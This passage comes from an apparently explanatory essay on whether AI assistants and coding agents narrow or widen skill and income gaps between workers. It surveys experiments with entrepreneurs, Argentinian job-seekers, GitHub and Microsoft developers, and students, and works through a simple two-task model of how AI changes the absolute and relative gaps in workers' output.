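Otis and colleagues found the opposite in Kenya, where they gave small-business owners an AI adviser. It had no clear effect on average revenue or profit, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. A probable reason is that the owners had to decide which advice to follow and then carry it out, whereas a support agent can send a customer a suggested answer almost unchanged. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that, on a task beyond the model's abilities, even the consultants who used it were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution than those who did not.

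Benzell and Myers (2025) list ten such experiments in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*. AI reduced the differences between workers in seven, including those on legal work, advertising and taxi driving, and increased them in the other three, on entrepreneurship, investment analysis and competitive debating. But most of this early work is about tools that suggest text or answer questions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the early work did not cover agents, which can carry out a whole task by themselves.

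### People with different schooling

Most of the early experiments compared people in the same job, whom an employer had already selected for similar abilities. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45, some with little or no education after school and others who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course. Between September and November 2025, each participant received an e-mail from a fictional boss, studied several documents, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, partly to measure how much AI helped.

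Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. The assistant raised the more educated group's scores by 0.834 and the less educated group's by 1.242, which cut the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. In the chat logs, both groups got a lot of help, but more educated people gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organised the work better, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

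This is strong evidence about a short task because access to the assistant was assigned at random. It is weaker evidence about careers because the task took about 20 minutes, needed no knowledge of a particular company, and came with all the relevant information.

Workers in real jobs can also choose how much to use the assistant, which may help weaker workers catch up. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, the customer-service agents with the lowest past ratings used AI for 39.3% of their work, compared with 18.3% for those with the highest.

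### Programmers with agents

Programming is now the best place to study more capable tools, because programmers adopted them early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each person who began using AI with a similar person one year earlier, and counted commits (saved batches of changes).

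Agents that write code alongside the developer roughly doubled the number of commits, about three times the gain from the autocomplete tools of 2022. The table shows the effect on the least active and most active quarter of developers, 21 to 30 weeks after they started using the agents.

| | Least active quarter | Most active quarter | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly commits before | 0.4 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 52 |
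| Increase with agents | 217% | 62% | | |
| Weekly commits after | 1.3 | 33.5 | 32.3 | 26 |

The relative gap halved, while the absolute gap grew by more than half. An article about this study could therefore truthfully report that AI helps the weakest most, in percentage terms, or the strongest most, in absolute terms.

Activity is an imperfect measure of ability, though, because some of the least active developers may be experts who do most of their work elsewhere. The developers also chose when to start using agents, and may have done so because they were about to begin a large project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI. Those developers' commits rose by 23% in the long run, so a busy period might explain some of the effect of agents but probably not most of it.

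*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, after the company offered them Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The data covered seniority as well as output. Early users completed about 24% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The gain had not clearly faded after four months.

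Murphy-Hill and colleagues then compared weeks in which the same engineer did and did not use an agent. In weeks when they used one on three days, mid-level engineers had about 21% more pull requests, and the increase was larger for junior engineers and senior managers. One engineer in the company's survey had doubted that juniors could use agents well, because they "don't know what they don't know". The output figures do not support that worry, but they do not measure code quality. Engineers may also have used agents more in weeks with easier work. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools.

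Senior engineers below management were somewhat more likely to try the agent (at one grade, their odds were about 22% higher), while juniors were 13 to 14% less likely. So the people who gained most from agents were not the quickest to adopt them.

### Studies where experts gained more

Daniotti et al. (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of about 160,000 developers from 2019 to 2024. Newcomers used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%. Yet at the average American level of use, senior developers' commits rose by 6.2%, while the effect on early-career developers was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers think experienced developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and notice mistakes in it.

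The data end before capable agents became common, which may explain why the gains were so much smaller than those Demirer and colleagues found. Errors by the detection program also bias the estimates downwards. So the study is good evidence that heavy use does not guarantee a large benefit, but not that today's beginners gain nothing.

Expertise does not always help either. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They knew their code so well that they had little to learn from the AI, and most were new to the main tool. The tools are also now nearly two years old. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes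 developers less effective?* reports that the only participant who had previously used the main tool for more than 50 hours was 38% faster with AI, although one person is far too few to prove anything.

Newer tools have not removed this problem. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers at a company spent two days testing agents on realistic tasks. With the agents, they did not finish more tasks, work faster or produce programs that worked better. The researchers thought inexperience with agents was a major reason. By the second day, the disadvantage of using agents had shrunk for code quality and readability, but most of it remained for how well the programs worked.

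*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that junior developers tended to benefit more than seniors, but studies disagreed. Some found smaller gains for seniors, some found no effect on them, and others found that only seniors benefited. Experience with the tools mostly increased the gains, and more complex work reduced them.

### Why the results disagree

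Benzell and Myers offer a simple explanation for much of this disagreement. In their model, a job consists of several tasks, and a worker hands a task to AI whenever the AI is better at it. AI's effect on the gap depends on whether the strong workers are better at every task, and on how good the AI is compared with each worker.

Suppose a job has two tasks, writing and judgement, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at each. A strong worker has a skill of 9 at both tasks, and a weak worker has a skill of 4 at both. The AI can do only the writing.

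| AI's skill at writing | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.5 |

At first only the weak worker uses the AI, so the absolute and relative gaps both shrink. Once the AI writes better than the strong worker, both workers use it and differ only in judgement. As the AI improves further, the absolute gap grows while the relative gap stays at 1.5. An experiment with an early model could therefore show that AI makes workers more equal, while the same experiment with a later model could show a wider absolute gap than before AI.

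But AI widens the gap when the better worker is worse at the task that AI can do. Suppose one person has 25 for judgement and 4 for writing, and another has 4 for judgement and 9 for writing. They produce 10 and 6. An AI with a writing skill of 9 raises the first person's output to 15 and leaves the second's unchanged, so the ratio of their output rises from 1.7 to 2.5. If a second AI then did the judgement with a skill of 25, both would produce 15.

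This fits the early studies fairly well. An AI support assistant supplies the good answers that novices lack, but an AI adviser does not run a business for its owner. The model explains losses less well because it assumes that workers always know when the AI is better than they are. The Kenyan owners and the consultants given a task unsuited to AI evidently did not know this. Knowing when to trust AI is itself a skill, and weaker workers may have less of it.

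Practice may also widen the gap between early and late users. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about four percentage points more likely than newer users to have successful conversations, after controlling for task, model, country and similar factors. If practice causes the difference, early users gain more from the same product and have more reason to keep using it. But people who got little from Claude may have stopped using it within six months, and Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded. The AI coding company Cursor gives a similar account of its customers. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz writes that experienced developers make more plans before they start and seem more proficient with agents.

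### From more code to more income

A large gain on one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. Demirer and colleagues found that AI agents working alongside developers increased lines of code by 741%, commits by 109% and releases (finished versions for users) by only 20%. People still had to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. The number of new apps rose in several online stores, but total use of new apps did not.

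Kremer's weak-link argument applies here too. If AI does nine out of ten tasks perfectly, the 0.99 team produces only 1.04 times as much as the 0.95 team, instead of 1.5 times. If companies respond by making products with 100 tasks, ten of which still need people, the ratio returns to 1.5. Andrey and Seth raised both possibilities, that AI might remove weak links or might make production more complex and pay more unequal.

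Workers may also learn less when AI does more for them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested 59 computer science students. Coding agents hid differences in the students' background skills, so weaker students could produce useful programs. But students who used agents understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend later. A person who depends on an agent keeps the advantage only while they can afford the agent.

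Other workers kept some of their gains. When the customer-support assistant broke down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it. Cruces and colleagues asked their participants to explain the business problem again without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did 0.171 standard deviations better than similar people who had not, but were still 0.2 behind more educated people who had also used it. People who used AI heavily did well on the original task even if they made little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard.

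These experiments mostly measure output, and higher output may not bring higher pay. Suppose a company pays $30 an hour for reports by graduates and $20 for worse reports by people without degrees. If AI makes the reports equally good, the company has no reason to keep paying different rates. It might pay everyone $30, or it might find so many qualified applicants that it can pay everyone $20. The pay gap would close either way, but the people without degrees would have more money to spend on the next enhancement only if their pay rose to $30.
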